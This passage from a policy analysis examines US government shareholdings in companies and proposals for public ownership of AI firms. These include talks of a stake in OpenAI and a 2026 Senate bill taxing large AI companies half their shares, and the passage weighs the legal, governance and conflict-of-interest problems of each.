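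These counts are approximate because no agency publishes an official list, as *Trump's Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies* (Ehsan, 2026) points out. Some of the companies are private and file no public accounts. Anyone who wants to know what the government owns has to piece it together from press releases and other companies' filings.

The government has owned shares before, usually in an emergency. By the mid-1930s a federal agency, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, held stakes in about half the country's banks. In 2008 and 2009 the Treasury took shares in banks and carmakers under a law with an expiry date, and later sold them. Klaassen argues that the new stakes differ because they are meant to give the government control rather than to rescue companies, and have no planned end. Her point about control fits US Steel better than Intel. She is right that neither stake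 has a planned end, although the Intel agreement has let the government sell its shares in broad public offerings since their first anniversary.

No general law authorizes the government to buy into American companies. Harrell explains that the administration seems to rely on loose wording in several laws:

- **Foreign takeovers.** The Defense Production Act lets a government committee set conditions on a foreign purchase that might threaten national security. The golden share in US Steel was one such condition.
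- **Chip subsidies.** The CHIPS Act lets the Commerce Department make agreements "on such terms as it may determine appropriate." The department can read this as permission to ask for shares. In 2022 the Senate did not adopt an amendment from Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren that would have required it to do so.
- **Defense supplies.** Another part of the Defense Production Act covers the development of industrial capacity. The Defense Department apparently used it to arrange for 15% of MP Materials, which mines rare earth metals.
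- **Development finance.** A 2018 law expressly lets a federal agency, the Development Finance Corporation, buy minority stakes. This is the clearest authority, but Congress created the agency to promote development around the world.

The first of these powers would be of limited use against an American AI company, because it applies only when a foreign investor is buying a stake. The government can also apply pressure by offering subsidies and contracts, or by withholding permission to export chips and models.

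Courts have hardly examined these deals. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had illegally seized steel mills against their owners' wishes. Trump has instead obtained each company's agreement, which makes the companies unlikely to sue. Shareholders' interests can differ from the company's, and one lawsuit by an Intel shareholder has produced revealing documents. In *National Security and the New Command Economy* (2026), the law professors Kristen Eichensehr and Ashley Deeks call the administration's interventions "unusual and occasionally illegal."

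### The talks about AI companies

The government's stakes have moved closer to AI. In late July 2026 the Commerce Department signed letters of intent with seven companies in the AI supply chain, including the chip manufacturer GlobalFoundries, according to Stoll's *Trump Admin Eyes Government Stakes In 7 More Companies*. The Steady State's *When Trump Buys a Piece of America* adds that the department planned to give the companies $874 million from the CHIPS Act in return for minority stakes that would not give it control.

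By then, OpenAI had offered something similar without asking for a subsidy. In April 2026 it proposed a public wealth fund that would own a stake in AI companies and share the returns with citizens. In June, Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reported that Trump was interested in stakes in the largest AI companies, mainly for profit. He said he "should be a stockbroker" and pointed to Intel. On June 6, Chen's *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake* (2026) reported that talks with OpenAI had begun but the two sides had not settled the details.

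On July 2, The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reported that the discussions were at an early stage. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had argued that a financial stake was the best way for the public to share in AI's gains. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* put the proposed donation at 1% to 5% of the company. At a valuation of $852 billion, 5% would be worth $42.6 billion. Anthropic said it was not taking part.

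A gift of new shares would cost taxpayers nothing, but it would reduce every existing shareholder's percentage of OpenAI by a twentieth. The OpenAI Foundation's original 26% would become 24.7%, and Microsoft's 27% about 25.7%. The Foundation would still appoint all the directors, so the new stake would not change who controls OpenAI unless the government also negotiated special powers.

By December 5 neither OpenAI nor the government had announced an agreement, and attention had shifted to Nvidia. Trump said on November 24 that he had considered having the government own part of the company. EconoTimes' *Trump Raises Prospect of U.S. Government Ownership in Nvidia* (2026) noted that nobody had disclosed a price or percentage. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) reported that senior White House officials have since said that people should take the idea seriously.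 Primack expects resistance in Congress, where members of both parties are frustrated with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and with the White House.

The deals and proposals so far give the government very different rights:

| Company | Profit rights | Votes | Vetoes | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Steel | Apparently none | Appoints one director | Eleven kinds of decision | Review of a foreign takeover |
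| Intel | 9.9% of the shares, plus warrants | 9.9%, usually cast as the board recommends | None | CHIPS Act |
| Seven AI suppliers (planned) | Minority stakes | Too few for control | None announced | CHIPS Act |
| OpenAI (discussed) | 1% to 5% | Not announced | None announced | Unclear; a donation |

### A regulator that owns shares

Critics of these stakes worry about a conflict of interest. A government that owns part of an AI company gains when the company's profits rise, so it has a reason to relax rules that would reduce those profits. The Steady State compares this to a referee who joins one of the teams.

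The size of this conflict depends on how much tax the government already collects from the company. Suppose a weaker safety rule adds $1 billion to OpenAI's yearly profit. At the full 21% tax rate, the Treasury would collect $210 million, and a 5% stake would add a claim to 5% of the remainder, or $39.5 million. A government that cared mostly about money would already have a strong reason to weaken the rule, and the shares would increase its gain by less than a fifth. But if OpenAI paid tax at only 3.5%, as Meta did for 2025, the Treasury would collect $35 million and the stake would add a claim to about $48 million. The shares would then more than double the government's gain from a weaker rule.

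The danger is clearer when a decision helps one company at another's expense. If regulators delay a model from Anthropic and $1 billion of profit moves to OpenAI, the Treasury collects about the same tax, provided the two companies pay at the same rate. But a government with 5% of OpenAI and none of Anthropic would gain $39.5 million from its share of the after-tax profit. The stake would therefore give it a reason to favor OpenAI, which taxing the whole industry's profits does not.

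Some existing stakes have this problem. The Defense Department guaranteed MP Materials a minimum price for some of its metals and promised to buy its magnets, and both commitments make the government's 15% stake in the company more valuable. With a stake in Nvidia, the conflict could involve national security, because the government decides which chips the company may sell to China. As a shareholder, it would profit from approving more sales, on top of the share of revenue it has already demanded for some of them.

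Officials can take political credit for the government's profits, though they do not personally receive them. Primack notes that Trump regularly boasts about Intel's rising share price. Trump may also have had his own money at stake. Fortune reported that accounts in his name began buying Intel shares in March 2026, months after the government's investment had pushed up the price. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says his children manage his assets in a trust. CBS News also reported that he owned millions of dollars of Nvidia stock while pushing for Huang's reinstatement, which sent the share price up sharply. An ethics law could forbid such personal holdings without affecting what the government may own.

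### Favors in both directions

A company may also offer shares to win over its regulator. On June 26, 2026, less than a week before the 5% proposal became public, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The two sides had been discussing a wealth fund for more than a year, according to Free Press Journal, so the delay cannot have prompted the offer. But OpenAI was offering the government billions of dollars in shares while officials were deciding who could use its newest model. Such a gift can affect how officials treat the company even if neither side proposes a trade.

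At Intel the pressure came from the government. Papers prepared for Intel's board, which became public through the shareholder's lawsuit, describe a warning from a Commerce Department lawyer to the company's chief financial officer. According to Primack, the lawyer said that Intel should not make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation." According to the papers, "rejection will have consequences," and the board should consider how a friendly administration could help Intel, including with customers. These are Intel's records of what its chief financial officer heard, and the full notes of the board's meetings remain sealed at the company's request. If the records are accurate, Intel's consent was much less voluntary than the legal defense of these deals assumes.

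The offer of help with customers matters as much as the threat. A chip buyer that hopes for a government contract or an export license may feel it should order from Intel, which the government partly owns. Intel's competitors would then lose business without any change in regulation.

### What a passive stake can do

The best defense of these deals is that the public helps to pay for new technology and should share in its success. Shares can provide that return when taxes don't, because they can gain value even if the company reports no taxable income. The Biden administration accepted part of this argument when it asked chip makers receiving more than $150 million in federal funding to share unexpectedly high profits. The government can also collect the gains without interfering in the company if it has no say in how the company is run.

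The financial gain from Intel is real, but the gain from OpenAI would be modest at first. A $42.6 billion stake in OpenAI, divided among about 340 million Americans, comes to $125 each. If a fund kept the shares and paid out 4% of their value every year, each person would get $5 a year. OpenAI would have to become ten times as valuable to raise that to $50.

A passive stake can also make it harder for a company to do business abroad. Intel, which made 76% of its sales outside the United States, warned investors that other countries might impose extra rules on it because the US government owned part of it. An AI company could face similar problems, since a foreign ministry or hospital might hesitate to send confidential data to a business partly owned by the US government.

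Conservatives and progressives disagree about what should happen next. Lincicome, who writes for the free-market Cato Institute, says state ownership threatens the competition that made the country rich. *The Trump administration is taking stakes in more companies* (Schatz, 2026) reports that former Biden officials are among the Democrats who want their party to consider similar stakes, with more safeguards and better coordination. *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* (Mueller, 2026) reports that progressives are already planning how to use such holdings after the 2028 election. A veto or a block of votes passes to whoever wins the next election, so both parties have a reason to ask what their opponents would do with any power they create.

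An independent fund could reduce the conflict of interest. It would hold the shares without voting them, publish a full list of its holdings, and have no contact with the officials who approve models or export licenses. It would also need to own the same percentage of every large AI company, so that the government gained nothing by favoring one over another. Voluntary deals are unlikely to produce equal stakes, because a company can decline, as Anthropic did. Equal stakes would almost certainly require a law that applied to all of these companies, as Sanders has proposed in his bill.

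## 2026: A bill to take half the shares of large AI companies

On June 18, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would make every large AI company give the public half of its shares. This tax would be mandatory, unlike OpenAI's offer of up to 5%, which the company could withdraw. Sanders took the idea from two law professors, Bearer-Friend and Polcz, whose 2025 paper *Sharing the Algorithm* proposed a one-time tax that AI companies would pay in their own stock.

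### Why a tax in stock

Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that AI companies owe the public something for training models on people's work without permission. They also expect AI to displace workers, which would shrink the taxes on wages just as more people need help. A cash tax could raise money for both purposes, but they prefer stock for several reasons:

- A young company with losses owes no income tax, but it can still issue shares. They cite an analysis in which OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion in a year.
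- New shares dilute every owner, including a foreign state fund that the United States could not tax directly.
- The company doesn't have to find any cash.
- Shares can carry votes and board seats, so the public would learn about decisions before the company made them.

A small precedent is a private lawsuit against the facial-recognition company Clearview AI. In March 2025 a judge approved a settlement that gives the people who sued a 23% stake in the company.

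The article compares three kinds of ownership:

| What the public receives | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The same mix of shares the company already has | Companies know how to issue them, and private owners of the same shares will protect their value | The public's votes vary with each company's share structure, and it also gets part of unrelated businesses |
| Part of a new entity that holds only the AI business | It leaves other businesses alone and works alike for every company | Insiders can more easily move profits out of the entity, and its shares may be hard to sell |
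| A new kind of share whose terms Congress sets | Congress can choose the votes, board seats and profit rights | Corporations, partnerships and other firms each need different terms |

Bearer-Friend and Polcz wanted the public to have some influence but not a controlling interest. They left the rate to Congress and compared it to the German rule that reserves some board seats for workers. A public fund would hold the shares and vote them. Congress could instead give shares directly to citizens, who would notice the benefit more. But most small shareholders don't vote, so the public would have little influence.

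### Older plans for taxes in shares

Sweden once came close to such a tax. In the mid-1970s Rudolf Meidner, an economist for the country's trade unions, proposed that larger companies give worker-controlled funds new shares each year worth 20% of their profits. At a company whose yearly profit was 10% of its value, the funds would receive new shares worth 2% of the company each year and would own half of it after 35 years. Employers fought the plan. Parliament passed a weaker version in 1983, under which the funds bought shares on the market with money from a profits tax. A new government abolished the funds after the 1991 election.

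The economist Dean Baker argued in 2014 and 2017 that companies should give the US government stock instead of paying corporate tax. As Avi-Yonah explains, Baker thought the tax already made the government a partner, since the government takes 21% of a company's profits and bears part of its losses through deductions. A 21% shareholding would have much the same effect but be harder to avoid, because a company cannot easily hide profits from one shareholder while paying them to the rest.

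Sam Altman's 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* proposed an American Equity Fund. Large companies would pay the fund 2.5% of their market value in shares every year, and landowners would pay 2.5% of their land's value in cash. The fund would distribute the cash and shares to all adults. At that rate, the original shareholders would own half of a company after about 27 years. Sanders wants to take half at once and have one public body vote those shares.

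### Which companies would owe the tax

The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would impose the tax on any company that, together with its affiliates, takes in more than $200 million a year from AI businesses. These include AI data centers, the hardware inside them, advanced robotics, and models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. At the training speed assumed earlier, 2,900 H100s would perform that many operations in 100 days. The Treasury would have to adjust the model threshold every year as training methods improve.

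The bill reaches well beyond the leading labs. *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) describes it as covering the industry from AI developers to semiconductor manufacturers. Its definition of hardware includes computers and networking equipment for AI data centers, so a mid-sized server maker with no control over any AI model could lose half its shares. The threshold is also abrupt. The owners of a robotics company worth $4 billion would lose about $2 billion when its yearly sales passed $200 million, so they would have a strong reason to keep sales just below that level.

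Like the FRONTIER Act's revenue tests, the receipts test would miss a lab that let only its own staff use its models. This gap is odd, since the designers chose this tax partly because income taxes miss companies with no profits.

Companies that also have other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from AI. The AI company could not own, finance or share directors with a business outside AI, and no entity with another kind of business could hold a stake in it. Microsoft would therefore have to give up its 27% of OpenAI. Read literally, the clause could also stop banks and insurers from owning AI shares. Google could keep its models and AI data centers together, since both count as AI businesses, but would have to split them from advertising. It's hard to say which side a search engine that answers questions with an AI model belongs on. AT&T took almost two years to give up its local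 telephone companies after agreeing to, so 90 days looks unrealistic for Google.

### How 100 shares become 200

A company cannot pay the tax with shares that already exist. It must issue new ones until the fund holds 50% of every class. If it has *N* shares and the fund is to own a fraction *t*, the number of new shares is

***N* × *t* / (1 − *t*)**

If a company has 100 shares and *t* = 0.5, it issues another 100. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from the American Action Forum, a center-right research group, gives the same figure. Existing shareholders keep their shares, but each one now represents half as much of the company.

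Take a founder with 13% of the profits and 61% of the votes, roughly Zuckerberg's position at Meta. Suppose Meta's AI business became a separate company with the same classes of shares and the same owners:

| | Profits before | Profits after | Votes before | Votes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 13% | 6.5% | 61% | 30.5% |
| Other private shareholders | 87% | 43.5% | 39% | 19.5% |
| Public fund | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

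The founder can no longer decide anything alone. On paper, the fund cannot either, because a proposal normally needs more than half the votes. With exactly half, the fund can block any proposal, but it needs the support of at least one other shareholder to pass one.

In practice the fund would come closer to full control, because some shareholders don't vote. About 92% of Meta's votes were present at its May 2026 meeting. If private shareholders turned out at the same rate after the tax, they would bring 46% of the company's votes to the meeting and the fund would bring 50%, giving the fund 52% of the votes present. Many American companies also elect directors by plurality, so the candidates with the most votes win even without a majority. The fund could then fill the whole board unless nearly all the private shareholders voted for the same rival candidates.

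The fund could also gain a majority of the votes if the founder sold shares. The shares he sold would lose their extra votes, while the fund would keep its own ten-vote shares and so hold more than 50% even at full turnout. The founder would similarly lose voting power if the company underpaid the tax, because the penalty is based on a 60% stake instead of 50%. The company with 100 old shares would have to issue 150 new ones, leaving the founder with 24.4% of the votes.

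Taking half of every class of shares would also disrupt some safety arrangements. Anthropic's trustees use a special class of shares to choose directors. If the fund held half of that class, the trustees could no longer choose directors without its agreement, even though the bill is not aimed at owners like them.

The tax is also a poorly targeted way to reduce a founder's power. Of every $100 it took from Meta's shareholders, about $13 would come from Zuckerberg and $87 from everyone else, including pension savers. A rule of one vote per share would reduce his voting power more than the tax would, at no cost to the other shareholders.

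### Seven commissioners and their directors

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury, would vote the public's shares. The president would appoint its seven members with the Senate's consent, choosing four from the Senate majority leader's lists and three from the House Speaker's. No more than four could belong to the same party. Commissioners could not own shares in AI companies, have worked for one in the previous two years, or take a job with one for five years after leaving the commission. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter, which is far more than anyone discloses about the government's current stakes.

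The commission would place as many directors on each board as its votes allowed. Ordinary directors must serve the company and its shareholders, but the commission's directors would pursue worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when this reduced profit. Shareholders could not sue them for doing so. They could vote, for example, to delay a risky model even if the delay cost the company billions of dollars.

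In *Everyone Wants to Tax A.I*, Coy asked how a public fund should vote when the interests of investors and the public diverge. The bill puts the public first, but its five goals can conflict. For example, a model that replaces call-center workers may increase competition while harming worker welfare. Seven people would have to choose between these goals for each company, with little guidance from Congress.

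### Where the yearly payment would come from

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, estimated that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could start by paying more than $1,000 a year to everyone in America. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people. But the bill only authorizes Congress to spend that amount. Congress would have to approve the money every year and could use it for health care, education or housing instead.

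Raising cash from the shares would be harder than acquiring them. Avi-Yonah points out that AI companies don't typically pay dividends, so the government would have to sell shares to raise revenue, and might eventually have none left. To collect $350 billion in dividends from its half of each company, the fund would need the companies to pay out $700 billion, more than twice what Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Tesla together earned in the United States in 2025. If it instead sold 5% of its remaining shares every year, its stake would fall from 50% to about 30% after ten years.

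In a 2025 article, Bearer-Friend and Polcz opposed trading the shares, because the public would lose its voice, and suggested borrowing against them. A year later, in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, they wrote that the fund could regularly sell shares without weakening its influence, because it would start with so many. That is true only of small sales, and if the fund held exactly half the votes, even a small sale would end its guaranteed veto. Borrowing would preserve the veto, but ten years of payments would leave a debt of $3.5 trillion. Interest at 5% would be $175 billion a year, half the annual payment. Borrowing works if the shares gain value faster than the debt grows.

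A fund limited to one industry would also be a risky source of household income. Alaska's oil fund, one of the bill's models, holds many kinds of assets, yet its yearly payment fell from $3,284 a person in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025. Sanders's office says that companies, not the government, would bear the losses if AI shares fell. The government would not have paid for the shares, but a 50% fall in their price would still halve the fund and the payments based on it.

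### A golden share instead

Avi-Yonah thinks the best reason for public ownership is regulation, and that regulating this way requires a golden share, which the proposal lacks. He was writing about the limited rights in the 2025 article, and Sanders's bill would give the fund much more power, with half the votes. But shareholders don't normally vote on whether to release a model or move its weights abroad. The fund could influence those decisions only through its directors, while a golden share could require the government's consent to each one. A golden share would also leave private owners their profits, so the government could get a veto without taking trillions of dollars.

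He also worries that if an AI system half owned by the public caused a disaster, voters might blame the government for not preventing it, and that politicians who foresaw this might avoid the investment. A golden share has the same weakness, perhaps to a greater degree, because a minister who had approved a dangerous release could not claim to have been outvoted. Bearer-Friend and Polcz rely on the commission's independence to keep politicians at a distance. They also argue that a law is more predictable for companies than private bargaining with a president. In August 2026, they called OpenAI's voluntary approach a mistake in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*.

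### The price of raising new money

The tax is less of a one-time tax than its supporters suggest. Whenever a company later issues shares, to investors or employees, it must give the fund an equal number for free. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion after the tax and raises $10 billion by selling new shares at a fair price:

| Billions of dollars | Before the sale | After the sale |
|---|---|---|
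| Public fund | 50 | 55 |
| New investors | 0 | 10 |
| Earlier private shareholders | 50 | 45 |
| Whole company | 100 | 110 |

New investors won't pay $10 billion for less than $10 billion of shares, so the earlier private shareholders lose $5 billion to the fund. They break even only if the company uses the $10 billion to add $20 billion to its value. The rule in effect taxes new share capital at 50%.

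A company could avoid this by borrowing or by spending its own profits. That would favor rich companies over young labs, which have few profits and usually sell shares to pay for chips. It would also push the industry toward debt, which made the electricity pyramids fragile in the 1930s. Without the matching rule, a company could issue shares until the fund's stake was trivial. But Congress could get most of that protection by exempting shares sold for cash at a fair price and adjusting the fund's votes separately.

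Bearer-Friend and Polcz accept that their tax would reduce investment in AI and that a public voice on boards could slow some development. They consider these effects less serious than the harms of AI, and expect the profits to keep attracting capital. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, so he may even see less investment as a benefit. But his rule would apply equally to a lab racing to build a dangerous model and a company building safer warehouse robots.

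### Companies that leave

Harpaz (2025), in *SSRN Review & Roundup*, asked whether the United States would fall behind if it adopted such a tax alone. The bill is meant to stop companies from avoiding the tax by changing only their legal home. If an American AI company moved its legal home by merging into a foreign company, tax law would still treat it as American if its former shareholders owned more than half of the new company. The same would apply if its managers stayed in the United States along with at least 25% of its staff, pay, assets or income. A company that does substantial business in its new home country would be exempt from these rules.

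These rules don't stop a founder from starting the next company in London or Singapore. The bill's definition of an AI company doesn't depend on nationality, so under its terms TSMC would also owe half its shares. But the Treasury has no practical way to make a Taiwanese company issue them, so the burden would fall on companies that American courts can reach. Those companies seem unlikely to leave suddenly, because existing data centers would be slow to move and the American market is hard to give up. The bill would have a larger effect on where people start new ones.

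### One owner in every lab

The American Action Forum objects that a single owner would sit on the boards of competing companies, which antitrust law generally forbids individual directors to do. If a customer worth $100 in profit switches from Anthropic to OpenAI, the fund gains $50 in OpenAI and loses $50 in Anthropic. But if the two companies cut their prices to compete and customers save $100, the fund loses $50, so managers who cared about the fund's wealth would prefer the companies not to compete.

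The bill forbids the commission to vote in any way that coordinates competitors' conduct, or has that effect. The Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this, because all the fund's directors would have the same goals. A public owner of half of every leading lab would also be in a unique position to make them all pause a dangerous line of research together, so that none lost ground by being careful. But the pause would almost certainly affect how the labs competed, so the commission might break the law by voting for it. Congress could allow common safety rules while still forbidding any agreement on prices or customers.

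Public directors would also gain influence over speech and research. China uses its 1% stakes in internet companies partly to influence what they publish, and Sanders's bill does not bar the commission from interfering with a model's answers about an election. A company would have little time to resist such interference if the commission was about to vote on its directors.

The First Amendment limits what officials may do here, but government ownership makes it harder to separate the government's actions from the company's. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court treated the passenger railroad Amtrak as part of the government because Congress had created it for public purposes and the government kept permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. An AI company that Congress did not create probably wouldn't meet that test, so its users could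 not invoke the First Amendment against the company itself. They would have to prove that officials had coerced the company, and informal pressure in a board meeting leaves little evidence. A clause forbidding the fund's directors to influence political content or choose research topics for partisan reasons would help, without weakening the fund's veto on safety grounds.

Supporters answer such objections by saying that AI is already a public resource, because companies built it from humanity's writing, art and code. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute replies that Norway's and Alaska's funds came from resources that governments already owned or controlled (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*). It's also unclear why the payments should go only to people in the United States if the claim rests on the work of all humanity.

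### A tax or a taking

The Constitution lets Congress collect property as a tax without paying for it, but requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property for public use. For half of these companies, that would be about $7 trillion. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect shareholders to sue, arguing that the bill is a taking that requires compensation.

Their main precedent is *Leonard v. Earle* (1929), in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax from oyster packers in empty shells, which the state used to rebuild the oyster beds. The case shows that a tax need not be paid in cash, but the shells, unlike shares, gave Maryland no votes in the packers' business.

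Courts look at several features to tell a tax from a taking, and the bill has some of each. A tax usually falls on a broad group by a general rule. The bill applies to every company that meets its criteria, though there may be few of them. A taking usually concerns specific property, while a tax creates a general debt payable in something interchangeable, like money. Shares that trade on an exchange are close to money, but nobody has tested whether they are close enough, and many AI companies are private. The shares would also go to a special fund, which makes the bill look more like a taking than if they went into the general budget.

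Bearer-Friend and Polcz say that issuing new shares only dilutes the old ones and does not confiscate them, but the economic effect is the same. Someone who owns ten of a company's 100 shares goes from owning a tenth of it to a twentieth, whether the government takes five of those shares or makes the company issue 100 new ones to the government.

Requiring companies to pay in shares makes the tax useful as a limit on control, but also makes it legally vulnerable. Congress could strengthen its legal case by letting companies pay the same value in cash. A controlling founder who wanted to keep the votes would then have the company pay cash if it could, and the fund would get money instead of influence.

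### The rule on direct taxes

Even if courts accept the transfer of shares as a tax, Congress might have to divide it among the states by population. The bill tries to avoid this by calling the transfer an excise, which is a tax on an activity, in this case running a large AI business. An excise only has to be uniform across the country. But Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede in a footnote that the transfer's economic effect is closer to that of a property tax.

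The government has a reasonable historical argument that the Sanders tax is an excise. In *Flint v. Stone Tracy* (1911), the Supreme Court upheld a tax on corporate income as an excise on doing business as a corporation. Under the Revenue Act of 1918, companies paid an excise of $1 a year for every $1,000 of their capital stock. The Sanders tax also falls on the company and is based on its stock.

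The 1918 tax took a tenth of a percent, while Sanders's bill would take half, and a judge might doubt that a charge that large is for the activity and not for the stock itself. *Moore* doesn't settle the matter, because the Court expressly declined to address taxes on holdings. An excise need not be a tax on income, so the bill could survive even if the Court later held that income must be realized to be taxed.

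### A commission the president can dismiss

The commission's independence faces a more immediate legal threat. The bill lets the president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." Eleven days after Sanders introduced the bill, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the same words in the Federal Trade Commission's governing law. The Court held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the president must be able to dismiss at will anyone who exercises executive power.

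Bearer-Friend and Polcz had described the AI commission as modeled on the Federal Reserve. On the day it decided *Slaughter*, the Court upheld job protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of a "distinct historical tradition," according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Jones Day's *SCOTUS* (2026) calls the exception limited. The tradition goes back to the first national banks, and a body that votes shares in AI companies has no such history.

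Supporters have a better argument, because the Court left open the position of officials who exercise no executive power. It named three powers as clearly executive: making binding rules for private parties, deciding cases against them and suing them for the government. The commission would do none of these. It would vote shares, as any pension fund does. But a pension fund buys its shares, while the commission would get its shares because Congress had forced companies to issue them, and would vote them to carry out goals that Congress had set. A court could easily see that as executing the law.

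If the protection failed, judges would probably strike out that clause and leave the rest. The president could then dismiss commissioners who voted the wrong way. Replacements would need the Senate's consent, but the bill sets no quorum, so a president might leave the seats empty and let one or two loyal commissioners vote half the shares of every large AI company in the country. The president could then gain much of the control over AI that the bill is meant to take from a dozen executives.

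The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still use quorums and supermajorities. Because no party may have more than four commissioners, a rule that five must agree would always require someone from outside the largest party. This would make it harder for the president to control the fund, but the president could still stop the commission from acting by firing three members. The fund's shares would then go unvoted, and the founder's 30.5% would again be 61% of the votes cast.

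### Full nationalization and the bill's prospects

A government that wanted complete control could buy whole companies. Sanders's valuation of his fund's half implies a total price of about $14 trillion, which the Constitution would require the government to pay. The president could not seize the companies without Congress's approval either, since the Supreme Court ruled against Truman when he seized the steel mills. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness* that the government would take charge of the most advanced AI anyway, for national security. He imagined something like the Pentagon's contracts with weapons makers, with the labs still privately owned. That would be cheaper than nationalization and might involve Congress even less.

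David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalization (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). Altman told Sanders that he agreed with some public ownership but not with 50%. Trump said he liked the idea, then turned to voluntary deals.

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate on June 18 as S. 4825. To become law, it would need majorities in both houses and either Trump's signature or two-thirds of each house to override a veto. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will expire and Sanders would have to introduce it again.
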